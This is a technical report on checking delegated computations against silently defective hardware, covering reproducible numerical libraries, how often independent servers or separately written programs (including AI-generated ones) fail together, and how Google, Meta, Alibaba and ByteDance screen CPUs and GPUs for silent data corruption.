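An update can suddenly make defective machines unreliable, even if they had worked well for months. A client who relies on several servers is safer if they don't all update on the same day. If the old and new versions are meant to produce identical bits, the client can check the updated servers' results against those from servers that haven't updated.

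### The cost of making honest servers match

Nicely's advice to use different chips and different software is hard to follow in refereed delegation, because honest servers' outputs must match bit for bit. For machine learning, Arun and colleagues achieve bitwise agreement with RepOps, their library of common neural-network operations.

In matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets a GPU compute many of these sums at once, in any order, but it adds the products within each sum one at a time, always in the same order. It also includes its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, so their results don't vary between chips.

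The GPU can no longer split up a long sum to save time. For large matrices, RepOps took about 35% longer than Nvidia's standard software on a T4 GPU and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. (The introduction to the Verde paper gives a figure below 30%, which these measurements don't support.) For small matrices, the extra time was around 200%. Arun and colleagues also measured the extra time for whole models:

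| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The library slows larger models on larger GPUs the least, which is encouraging because clients are most likely to delegate those jobs. But these figures probably understate the slowdown for a modern AI company. They compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the only format it supported, while companies usually train in smaller formats on tensor cores, the GPU's special circuits for multiplying matrices. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as the GPU's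 general-purpose cores for some calculations. RepOps also ensured matching results only on a single GPU, and large training jobs use thousands.

### What a bug in the shared library would do

If RepOps contained a bug that gave wrong results, every server that used it would make the same error. Their hashes would match, no dispute would start, and the client would accept the wrong answer.

Even if a dispute did start, the referee might not help. Suppose one server's programmers fix the bug in their own copy. That server now disagrees with all the others, and the search leads to the operation with the bug. If the referee recomputes it with the standard version of RepOps, she gets the same wrong value as the other servers and rejects the only server that was right. She can reduce this risk by checking with separately written code, but that code only runs when the servers disagree.

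Adding numbers in a fixed order can also make every server less accurate, even without a bug. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. A server that adds 20 million ones in sequence therefore never gets past 16,777,216. If it added them in two halves and combined the totals, it would get exactly 20 million. Sums in neural networks are much shorter, so the loss is usually tiny, but checking that the servers agree doesn't measure it.

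Khattak and Mikaitis wrote software models of the matrix units in 11 Nvidia GPUs and tested them on as many as ten million random inputs. Their tests missed one discrepancy, which they learned about when a user reported that a model didn't match the real chips. It affected sums of numbers smaller than about 10^-38, which ordinary random tests would rarely produce. If every server had used that model to define the right answer, comparing their results would never have exposed the mistake.

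### Why a shared library can still be worth it

The RepOps library makes results bitwise reproducible across different hardware, so a client can mix chip models and treat any difference in results, however small, as an error. Without it, a client who needs identical bits may have to choose servers with the same chip model, as some BOINC projects do, and accept the risk of a shared design error. RepOps would give a Pentium and a 486 the same instructions in the same order, so the Pentium's faulty division would immediately show up as a difference in their results.

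She may be giving up less variety than it seems. Most servers with Nvidia GPUs would probably use Nvidia's own library anyway and share its bugs. That library's code is secret, so outsiders can't inspect it. A small public library with a simple rule for every sum is easier to check, and programmers need to correct a mistake only once. Reproducible mistakes are also easier to find. The Pentium error became a scandal partly because anyone with the chip could type in Coe's numbers and see it.

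So far, however, Arun and colleagues have tested RepOps on only a limited range of hardware. They measured it on four Nvidia GPUs and wrote the code in Nvidia's programming system, so a bug in Nvidia's compiler could have affected all four. They also demonstrated matching results on a CPU and a GPU for some Llama models, which is stronger evidence that the method can work across different designs.

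### Matching bits with different software

Servers can produce the same bits without running the same library. Badash and colleagues wrote CPU code that reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPUs, including how each chip orders and rounds its sums. Its results matched the GPUs' exactly on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices and on much larger matrices. They didn't apply it to whole models, which also contain other operations, such as attention.

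CPU code that imitates a GPU also copies the GPU's known limits, so a match doesn't show that the answer is accurate. But comparing their results could reveal a rare design error in the GPU. The 100,000 tests involved about 410 million products, so they would have had less than a 5% chance of encountering an error that affected one product in 9 billion. If the tests missed such an error, the CPU code would probably give the correct product where the GPU didn't, and an auditor who compared them on a real job would see the difference.

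Arun and colleagues discuss another method, by Srivastava and colleagues, in which each server computes in a more precise format and then rounds the result. This removes most small differences without fixing the order of the sums. Two servers' results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 1.4999999 and the other 1.5000001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The first server therefore records that it rounded down, and the second rounds down too.

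This would let servers run differently written libraries, and a bug in one of them would usually cause a difference too large for rounding to explain. But the method depends on rounding differences never growing large enough to reach the digits the servers keep, which nobody can guarantee. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the records take 18 MB per training step, or 1.8 terabytes for 100,000 steps.

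A simpler option for RepOps would be for a separate team to write a second version from a public description of its rules. The rule for matrix multiplication takes only a few lines, so two teams could follow it and get identical bits. If at least one server ran the second version, a bug in either version would cause a dispute, and the search would lead to the operation where they differ. A programmer could then work out which version had followed the rules. An error in the rules themselves would still affect every server.

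## How likely are two servers to give the same wrong answer?

If two servers' chips fail independently, the chance that both corrupt the same small job is about one in a billion. Shared causes matter far more than coincidence. If just 1% of failures come from a cause that affects both servers, the chance is almost 300 times higher. The 1% is an assumption, and evidence from real chips gives only a rough idea of whether it is too high or too low.

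### Three things that must all happen

Defective chips can fool a client who compares two answers only if both servers have a defective chip, both chips make an error on her job, and both errors lead to the same output:

P(same wrong answer) = P(both defective) × P(both err, if both are defective) × P(same output, if both err)

Suppose two servers, each with a defective core, compute Int(1.1^53), whose correct value is 156. If one core gets powers wrong and the other fails only at encryption, the answers might be 0 and 156. If both get powers wrong, the answers might be 0 and 1. In either case the answers differ, so the client knows that something went wrong, though a referee can still accept a wrong answer when both servers err. The error goes unnoticed only if both cores return the same wrong number.

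The chance that two errors match depends partly on the kind of answer. If the client wants a yes or a no, two wrong answers always match. If two chips each flip one random bit of the same 64-bit number, their wrong answers match one time in 64. Errors from two chips with the same flaw may match much more often, since many defective chips keep flipping the same bits.

The length of the job also affects how likely two servers are to give the same wrong answer. Suppose two chips have the same flaw, and each gets one arctangent in 1,000 wrong, at random moments but always in the same way. If the job contains a single arctangent, both chips err one time in a million, and then their answers match. If it contains 10,000 arctangents, each chip makes about ten errors, almost certainly in different places, so the outputs will probably differ. A long job therefore makes errors more likely but identical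 errors much less likely. This doesn't hold if the chips fail every time on certain inputs, as core 59 did when the job ran in a single thread.

### Independent failures and common causes

Let p be the probability that a server's chip is defective. Alibaba's regular tests caught 0.348 defective CPUs per 10,000 in production, which gives p = 0.0000348. This is a rough stand-in, because the tests caught those chips over the whole study rather than at one moment, and they missed others. Assume the worst, that a defective chip always corrupts the job, and that each server uses one CPU. If the two servers fail independently, the probability that both fail is

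p² = 0.0000348² ≈ 1.2 × 10^-9

or about 1.2 in a billion.

Now suppose that a share β of each server's failures comes from a cause that makes all the servers fail together. Engineers call β the beta factor. The probability that two servers both fail becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 1%, the first term is 348 in a billion and the second is about 1.2 in a billion, so the total is about 3.5 in ten million. Adding a third server changes only the second term:

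| Servers that all fail | Independent failures | 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34,800 in a billion | 34,800 in a billion |
| Two | 1.2 in a billion | 349 in a billion |
| Three | 0.00004 in a billion | 348 in a billion |

If failures are independent, the third server makes a joint failure almost 30,000 times less likely. With a 1% common cause, it hardly helps.

In this model, β is roughly the probability that the second server fails if the first one has. If the servers failed independently, that probability would be 0.0035%, so a common cause behind only one failure in 29,000 would produce about as many joint failures as coincidence. Well above that level, the joint probability is nearly proportional to β, so a β of 0.1% or 10% would make the estimate about ten times lower or higher.

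Alibaba's study doesn't measure β. An operator could estimate it by checking how often other chips from the same purchase are also defective after one chip fails. This would measure only how often chips are defective together, and defective chips might still give different wrong answers.

Two servers are more likely to both fail than to give the same wrong answer, and the difference is greatest in large jobs. If each server spreads the job over 1,000 CPUs, the chance that both use at least one defective chip is about one in 850, even if failures are independent. But an identical error usually requires the same piece of the job to run on a defective chip at both servers, and the chance of this is about 1.2 in a million. Errors in different pieces will usually produce different outputs, unless the final answer is very short.

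### Do separate chips fail alike?

The best evidence that two servers can give the same wrong answer comes from two of Alibaba's defective processors, FPU1 and FPU2. Wang and colleagues counted how often each test used each instruction. They found that every test that used the arctangent instruction could produce errors on these chips, while every other test passed, so they suspect that this instruction is the source of the errors in both. In a longer account, they add that when the two processors ran the same test, the wrong bits clustered around the middle of the number on both. They attribute the similarity to the chips' shared microarchitecture, which they call M5.

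Alibaba found fewer than one defective chip in 10,000 of model M5. Nearly all chips of that model passed the same tests, so this doesn't look like the Pentium's division error, which was present in every copy of the flawed design. More likely, the M5 design left the arctangent circuit with little margin, and small manufacturing variations made a few chips fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some hardware design faults work this way, making a system very vulnerable to some stress rather than making it fail every time.

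Other chips of the same model had quite different defects:

| Model | Processor | Defective cores | Tests failed, out of 633 | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | FPU1 | 1 | 3 | Mathematical functions, in 64-bit and 80-bit numbers |
| M5 | FPU2 | 1 | 3 | Mathematical functions, in 64-bit and 80-bit numbers |
| M5 | SIMD2 | 1 | 1 | Matrices of 64-bit numbers |
| M2 | MIX1 | 16 | 25 | Matrices, checksums, text, large integers |
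| M2 | MIX2 | 16 | 24 | Matrices, checksums, hashing, bit operations |
| M2 | SIMD1 | 1 | 5 | Matrices of 32-bit numbers |
| M2 | CNST1 | 1 | 9 | Locks between threads, transactional memory |

MIX1 and MIX2 may be a second similar pair, since both had a flaw in the same unshared part of every core. But a job that SIMD1 gets wrong may run correctly on CNST1, and the other way round. The table is also too small and selective a sample for estimating how often two defective chips match. Alibaba found hundreds of defective chips, but the researchers kept only about 30 for close study and published details of 11.

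Wang and colleagues give another reason to expect similar failures. In a group of tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 tests found nothing, and the number was even higher on any single microarchitecture. They call this reasonable because companies buy chips in batches, and "a specific type or batch of CPUs may be vulnerable in the same way".

That is plausible, but the tests that found no faults are weak evidence for it. At Alibaba's overall rate, only about 18 of 50,000 CPUs would be defective. Many of the chips in the table failed five tests or fewer, so most of the 633 tests would find nothing even if every chip had a different flaw. The longer account also reports that several dozen of the tests that found nothing do find faults when run for longer, and it leaves out the sentence about types and batches.

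Even two chips with the same flaw may not both fail on the same computation. The cores of MIX1 failed the same tests at very different rates although they are on a single chip, so two separate chips will probably differ too.

### Sharing one chip, or only the heat

Two servers can also fail together simply because they share hardware. Cloud companies divide a CPU's cores among several virtual machines, each of which looks like a separate computer to the customer. A client might hire two companies that both rent from the same cloud and end up with two servers on one chip.

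If both servers run on the same chip, only that chip has to be defective. In about half of Alibaba's defective processors, every core was affected. The probability that both servers are on defective cores is therefore about half the probability that a chip is defective, or one in 57,000. This is more than 10,000 times higher than for two independent chips. The two cores may still fail at different rates. The rates are more alike if the servers share a core, which many CPUs allow by running two threads on it at once. Wang and colleagues found that, in most cases, a defective core affected all its threads, and the threads failed the same tests about equally often.

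A client can avoid this risk by asking for servers in different data centres. That also reduces the risk of shared heat, which can make two separate defective chips err at the same time. Suppose each chip corrupts 50% of jobs when it is hot and 1% when it is cool, and is hot a tenth of the time. Each then corrupts 5.9% of jobs overall. If the chips heat up independently, they both fail on 0.35% of jobs. If they share a room and heat up together, they both fail on 2.5%:

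0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.025

That is seven times as often, although neither chip has become less reliable. Heat matters less than a shared chip because it affects only chips that are already defective, so two servers in the same hot room would still each need a defective chip to give the same wrong answer.

### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Inputs can have the same effect as heat. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. This would be very reliable if the programs failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that they generally won't, even if the teams never communicate.

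Imagine a large population of programs that teams might write for the job. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, so θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. The argument has three steps:

- A program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs that users supply, its failure probability is E[θ].
- Two programs picked independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over the inputs, this is E[θ²].
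- The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging the last line gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what the joint failure rate would be if the programs failed independently. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than the first term alone would give, even if the client picks them independently.

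Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the other 1% causes a tenth of programs to fail. On average, a program fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but in this example they both fail on one in 10,000.

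In a more detailed example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that nearly 99% of inputs never cause a failure, that no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and that an average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed that programs fail independently would use five of them to keep the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but 17 would be needed. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration because they had no data on how the difficulty of inputs varies in practice.

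Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less accurate. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. A client who needs only one correct answer from three servers does better, because all three fail only 22% of the time.

These figures include every case in which several programs fail, even if their wrong answers differ. Eckhardt and Lee included differing answers deliberately, because they had in mind systems such as flight control, where a disagreement can be as dangerous as a wrong answer. The figures overstate the danger for a client who can stop when she sees a disagreement.

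Two chips can both err only if both are defective, so if a client picks them independently from one large pool, hard inputs can't raise the probability that both err above p². Variation in p between models or batches can raise it when both servers draw from the same model or batch. The same algebra applies, with p in place of θ.

Alibaba's defect rates ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 chips per 10,000 across nine processor models. If the models were equally common, the average rate would be about 3 per 10,000. If one server had a defective chip and the other used the same model, the chance that the second chip was also defective would be about 5.5 per 10,000. That is nearly double the average, but at 0.055% it is still far below the 1% in the earlier calculation, so differences between models don't justify a figure that high. A few very bad batches might, for instance if one batch in 300 had a 1%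 defect rate and accounted for nearly all the defects.

Software can do much worse, because a large share of programmers may make the same mistake.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested how often separately written programs fail together. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. It had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the project, but they could consult any books.

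Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out the same errors from all of them. The researchers also gave everyone the same function for comparing fractional numbers, because harmless rounding differences had counted as failures in an earlier experiment.

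They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a program failed a test if it crashed or got any value wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

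| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. A program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

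About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the students' programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Three such points form an angle of either 0° or 180°, depending on which point is taken as the corner, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, each time on an input that the first also got wrong.

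Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The researchers later found that seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs could also cause failures on the same inputs. Counting shared bugs is therefore a poor way to predict how often programs will fail together.

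### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it was a small class project with casual methods and too little testing, and their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The reply is convincing on most of these points. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate reported for the critics' experiments. The critics' main counterexample used a longer specification, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. The papers published on that experiment include no test of whether failures were independent. One of the critics had also worked on a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four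 universities, which did test for independence and likewise rejected it.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. This objection matters more for a client who compares answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true for a missile defence system, but a client who receives two different answers can investigate or hire another server. Knight and Leveson's 1,255 cases include any in which programs were wrong together, even if their answers differed, so the figure may overstate how often a client would be misled. Any overstatement is probably smaller for the final launch decision, since two programs that get a yes-or-no decision wrong must give the same answer.

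In their reply, Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Using separate programs therefore reduced failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs didn't fail independently on this particular problem, and said that other problems might give different results.

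Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still called the correlation between faults debatable nearly 20 years later, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005). Littlewood and colleagues took a position close to Knight and Leveson's in their 2001 review of the field. They wrote that using different programs improves reliability somewhat, but that assuming the programs fail independently is untenable and measuring how dependent their failures are is hard.

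### Programs written by AI

N-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving its original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

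On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is smaller than in 1986, when joint failures were ten times as common as expected under independence, but still far too large to be chance. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity, so either the AI agents misread passages that students had understood, or the specification was less clear than Knight and Leveson believed.

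Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of all possible groups never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

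A client who wants her servers to run different software can therefore get some protection cheaply by having different models write it. But she can't reliably estimate the risk by multiplying the programs' failure rates together, and asking one model to write the program in five languages is a poor substitute for using five models.

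## How do operators screen for defective processors?

Operators run test programs on their processors and check the results, first when a machine arrives and then every few weeks or months while it is in use. They remove any processor that fails. These tests catch many defective processors, but passing is weak evidence that a processor is sound, because a defective one can compute correctly for days and then fail on a different program or at a higher temperature.

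### From the factory to the data centre

Chip makers use two kinds of test, as Mitra and colleagues explain. Scan tests use circuits built into the chip to load chosen bits into its storage cells and read out the logic's output. System-level tests run whole programs. Makers also stress chips with heat and high voltage so that weak ones fail before they are sold. Because a factory makes millions of chips, makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical.

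The chips then pass through several more hands. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, describe the stages at Meta:

| Stage | Usual length of testing | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Minutes to a few hours | Faults that need a particular program, input or temperature |
| Assembly into racks | A few days to a week | Faults that tests of the whole rack don't exercise |
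| Installation in the data centre | A few hours to two days | Faults that appear after months of use |
| Service | Milliseconds to hours at a time | Faults that arise between tests, or that the tests don't trigger |

Companies used to stop testing processors once they were installed. They assumed that a chip that failed later would crash or report an error, but a silently defective chip does neither. In one of Meta's experiments, a device ran the same computation correctly once a day for six months and then failed.

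Google has published a count of where it found the defective machines of one widely used server platform. Each row includes only machines that the methods above it had missed:

| How Google found the machine | Share | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests after deployment | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crash records and other health data | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks in users' own software | 10% | 393 |

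Alibaba, by contrast, caught about 90% of its defective CPUs before production. The gap is partly because Alibaba counted only chips that its test suite exposed, while Google's total includes machines found because they crashed. But even among the machines that Google found by testing, only 30% failed before deployment, so the difference in counting can't explain the whole gap.

Mitra and colleagues also ran a large collection of tests on CPUs known to corrupt data and measured how often they gave wrong outputs. The median rate was one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking, or 820,000 per billion hours. If errors came at random at that rate, a two-day test would have only about a 4% chance of exposing the median chip. Real errors are much less evenly spread. A chip may fail one test every minute and never fail a different one, so the choice of tests probably matters more than their length.

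### Meta's Fleetscanner and Ripple

To reduce the working time lost to testing, Meta's first system, Fleetscanner, tests machines that are already out of use for maintenance, such as a repair or a software upgrade. Once the live work has moved elsewhere, Fleetscanner spends a few minutes running calculations with known answers. A machine that fails goes to a quarantine pool, where engineers study the fault and use it to improve the tests. According to Meta, a machine gets one of these tests about every 180 days on average.

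Meta's other system, Ripple, tests machines while they do live work. Each test lasts at most a few hundred milliseconds, and engineers adjust how often the tests run so that they barely slow each application. The engineers also built in safeguards, since a faulty test could make healthy machines fail across the company.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two systems on one family of CPU defects:

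| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 68 million in about three years | 2.5 billion a month |
| Average length of a test | 59 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Defects found | 93% | 77% |
| Defects that only this system found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About six months | About 15 days |

Ripple is faster than Fleetscanner, apparently mostly because it reaches every machine sooner. Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds of testing average about 110 million a month, close to Ripple's 100 million, but Fleetscanner has to wait until a machine is in maintenance to test it. Ripple also finds some faults that appear only when a chip switches rapidly between the test and other work, which doesn't happen during a long uninterrupted test. Other faults need the longer tests, so Meta keeps both tools.

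The percentages are shares of the defects that at least one system found, so they add up to 100% however many defects both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many defects both systems missed. For every 100 defects detected, Ripple found 70 of the 93 that Fleetscanner found, or about 75%, plus 7 that Fleetscanner missed. If Ripple also found 75% of all the defects that Fleetscanner missed, there would be about 9 of those, and about 2 would have escaped both systems.

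That estimate is almost certainly too low. It assumes that the two systems miss defects independently, but Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so each system is more likely to miss a defect that the other misses.

### Alibaba's Farron

Alibaba usually runs all 633 of the manufacturer's tests every three months. Each test gets one minute, so a round takes 10.55 hours. Most of that time goes to the 560 tests that never found a fault in one large group of CPUs.

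Wang and colleagues designed a replacement, Farron, that sorts the tests into three levels of priority:

- "Suspected" tests have already found an error on this particular processor.
- "Active" tests have found faults on other processors.
- "Basic" tests have never found anything.

Farron spends most of its time on suspected and active tests, and gives priority to those for features that the machine's application uses. It runs the other tests as time allows. It warms the chip up first and tests all the cores at once, because many faults appear only in a hot chip. A round takes 1.02 hours on average. On six defective processors, one round found a larger share of the known errors than a round of the old method.

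Some faults are rare and depend on heat. Testing for them would require keeping every chip hot for a long time, which could damage healthy ones. Farron tries to prevent the errors they cause by setting a temperature boundary and monitoring recent readings. If more than half of the readings are above the boundary, Farron treats the heat as normal for that application, raises the boundary and tests the chip for longer. If the chip is above the boundary only briefly, Farron slows the application until the chip cools.

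In trials that ran for hours, temperature control kept the chips below 59°C and prevented the errors. It slowed the applications for less than a second per hour on average. Testing and temperature control together took 0.017% to 0.145% of the machines' time, compared with 0.488% for the old method.

These results are promising, but six processors are a small sample, and they came from the company whose past test results set the priorities. Tests that had already caught these processors may have counted as active. A new kind of fault that only a basic test can find would get less testing under Farron than before.

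If Farron finds only one or two bad cores on a chip, it also stops using those cores and keeps the rest in service. Alibaba's existing practice is to retire the whole chip. That seems safer for delegated work, because cores with the same defect can fail at very different rates, and a core that passes the tests may still fail rarely.

### How engineers make the tests

A test has to trigger the fault and then detect the wrong result. To detect it, engineers usually compare the result with a known answer, run the same calculation on several cores and compare the outputs, or reverse the calculation and check whether this recovers the original input.

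CPU Check, which Google released publicly, relies on the last two methods. It encrypts and decrypts data, computes checksums of random data on different cores, and compares the parallel parts of vector calculations. Intel's OpenDCDiag, also public, uses all three methods. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusions with it as with the manufacturer's private suite, and recommend it to people who can't get the private one.

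SiliFuzz, another Google tool, creates tests automatically using fuzzing, in which software generates large numbers of inputs and keeps those that make a program do something new. Google can't see which circuits an input exercises inside another company's chip, so SiliFuzz first tries short sequences of instructions on an emulator, a program that imitates a CPU. According to SIGARCH, a sequence that triggers new behaviour in the emulator may also trigger interesting behaviour in a real chip. SiliFuzz then runs the sequence on real CPUs and checks the result.

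The emulator is only a rough guide because it doesn't reproduce the slow wires or heat of a real circuit. Two sequences that look the same in it may stress a real circuit very differently.

Vavelidou and colleagues built ITHICA, a tool that turns ordinary programs into tests. Real programs exercise a chip in more varied ways than most purpose-built tests, but many have no final answer to check, and some don't run the same way twice. ITHICA avoids both problems by repeating individual instructions and comparing the two results.

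To check memory, ITHICA reads a value back after the program stores it. This read usually comes from the cache, a small store of recently used data, so one version of the tool then clears the value from the cache and reads it again from main memory. On one server, that last read was the only check that detected the fault.

Vavelidou and colleagues added these checks to CPU Check and ran it on more than 3,000 servers that Google already suspected of being defective. ITHICA's checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by CPU Check's own checks. ITHICA also added checks to a set of ordinary data-centre programs that had none, and these programs exposed another 11 defective servers. When the researchers gave the tests equal time on the same servers, the modified CPU Check found 71 defective servers and SiliFuzz found 42.

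The 39% increase in defective machines found applies only to servers that Google had already set aside, often because an existing test had flagged them. ITHICA's gain across a whole data centre could well be larger, since the older tests had helped to choose these servers.

The extra instructions also slow programs down. Repeating the arithmetic makes CPU Check take 2.2 times as long, and the version that clears the cache takes about 42 times as long. This slowdown gave CPU Check's own checks fewer chances to find an error, but that can't fully explain the difference. On a smaller group of 14 servers, the researchers ran the original CPU Check at full speed for the same number of hours, and it missed at least four servers that ITHICA found.

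Operators have to keep repeating the screening as tests improve. Google re-screens all its machines whenever a substantially better test becomes available, according to its customer help page *Silent Data Corruption*. Meta can use Ripple to distribute a test for a newly discovered fault to all its machines within a couple of weeks.

### Screening GPUs

In *Proactive prevention*, Ketkar and abhijithmp describe how Google Cloud tests GPUs before customers use them. New and repaired machines first go through diagnostics, some developed with NVIDIA, and long periods of heat and mechanical stress. Google then runs storage and network tests along with realistic AI jobs, including LLM training, and checks these for silent data corruption. This can take from a few hours to several days. Once a machine is in service, Google monitors its health data and scans it from time to time when it is idle.

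Using real AI jobs is sensible, since Zheng and colleagues found that artificial workloads missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. But Ketkar and abhijithmp don't report how many defective GPUs the process finds or misses, so a customer can't tell how well it works.

Lei and colleagues studied eight machines at ByteDance that had passed strict stress tests but corrupted data after joining a training cluster. The vendor's diagnostics, which took hours, found faults in only two. They cite a previous detection rate of about 70% for such diagnostics and attribute the difference to the earlier screening, which had removed the GPUs with obvious faults.

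Their own system, AEGIS, found all eight when they ran a training job ten times on each machine. AEGIS checks calculations during training. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later, so AEGIS can compare the two versions with little extra computation. It also compares sums that should agree, and if they differ by a suspicious amount, repeats part of the calculation while the GPU waits for data.

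ByteDance used AEGIS to detect the 18 incidents during 35 million GPU-hours of training and trace them to 13 faulty GPUs. AEGIS slowed the training by 0.86%. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of that period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

A short test can easily miss a defective processor. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times with identical settings on one of the faulty GPUs, and only one run came out differently. A single-run test would have had a 98% chance of missing the defect. Errors were also rare on Google's defective accelerators. When Mitra and colleagues checked 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs, the median defective chip gave one wrong output per 1,090 hours of checking.

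### False accusations

Engineers can also mistake a healthy processor for a defective one. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported that further investigation confirmed defects in about half of the cores that people at the company had identified as suspect. The rest were a mix of healthy cores and cores whose suspected faults nobody could reproduce.

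Google moves suspect servers to a quarantine pool for more testing after failed tests, suspicious crashes, or customer complaints about corrupted data. When Vavelidou and colleagues tested this pool, they found errors on about 3% of the servers. The others could be healthy, have faults that aren't silent, or have silent faults that the tests didn't trigger.

Sending a chip back to its manufacturer doesn't always settle the question. Google returned a selection of suspect chips, fewer than 10% of those it had removed, and the manufacturers reported the following:

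| Manufacturer's finding | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| Couldn't reproduce a fault | 36% |
| Chip now failed tests that it had once passed | 29% |
| Old tests had missed the fault, but a new one finds it | 18% |
| Old tests had missed the fault, and no new test works yet | 10% |
| Chip was damaged on its way from Google | 7% |

Some chips in the first row were surely healthy, because when a system with several chips fails, Google's engineers may not know which one caused the failure and send them all to the manufacturer. But manufacturers may also miss defective chips, since they often can't run their customers' full programs and may never recreate the conditions in which those chips fail.

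A chip that passes a second round of tests may still be defective. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, and the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault.

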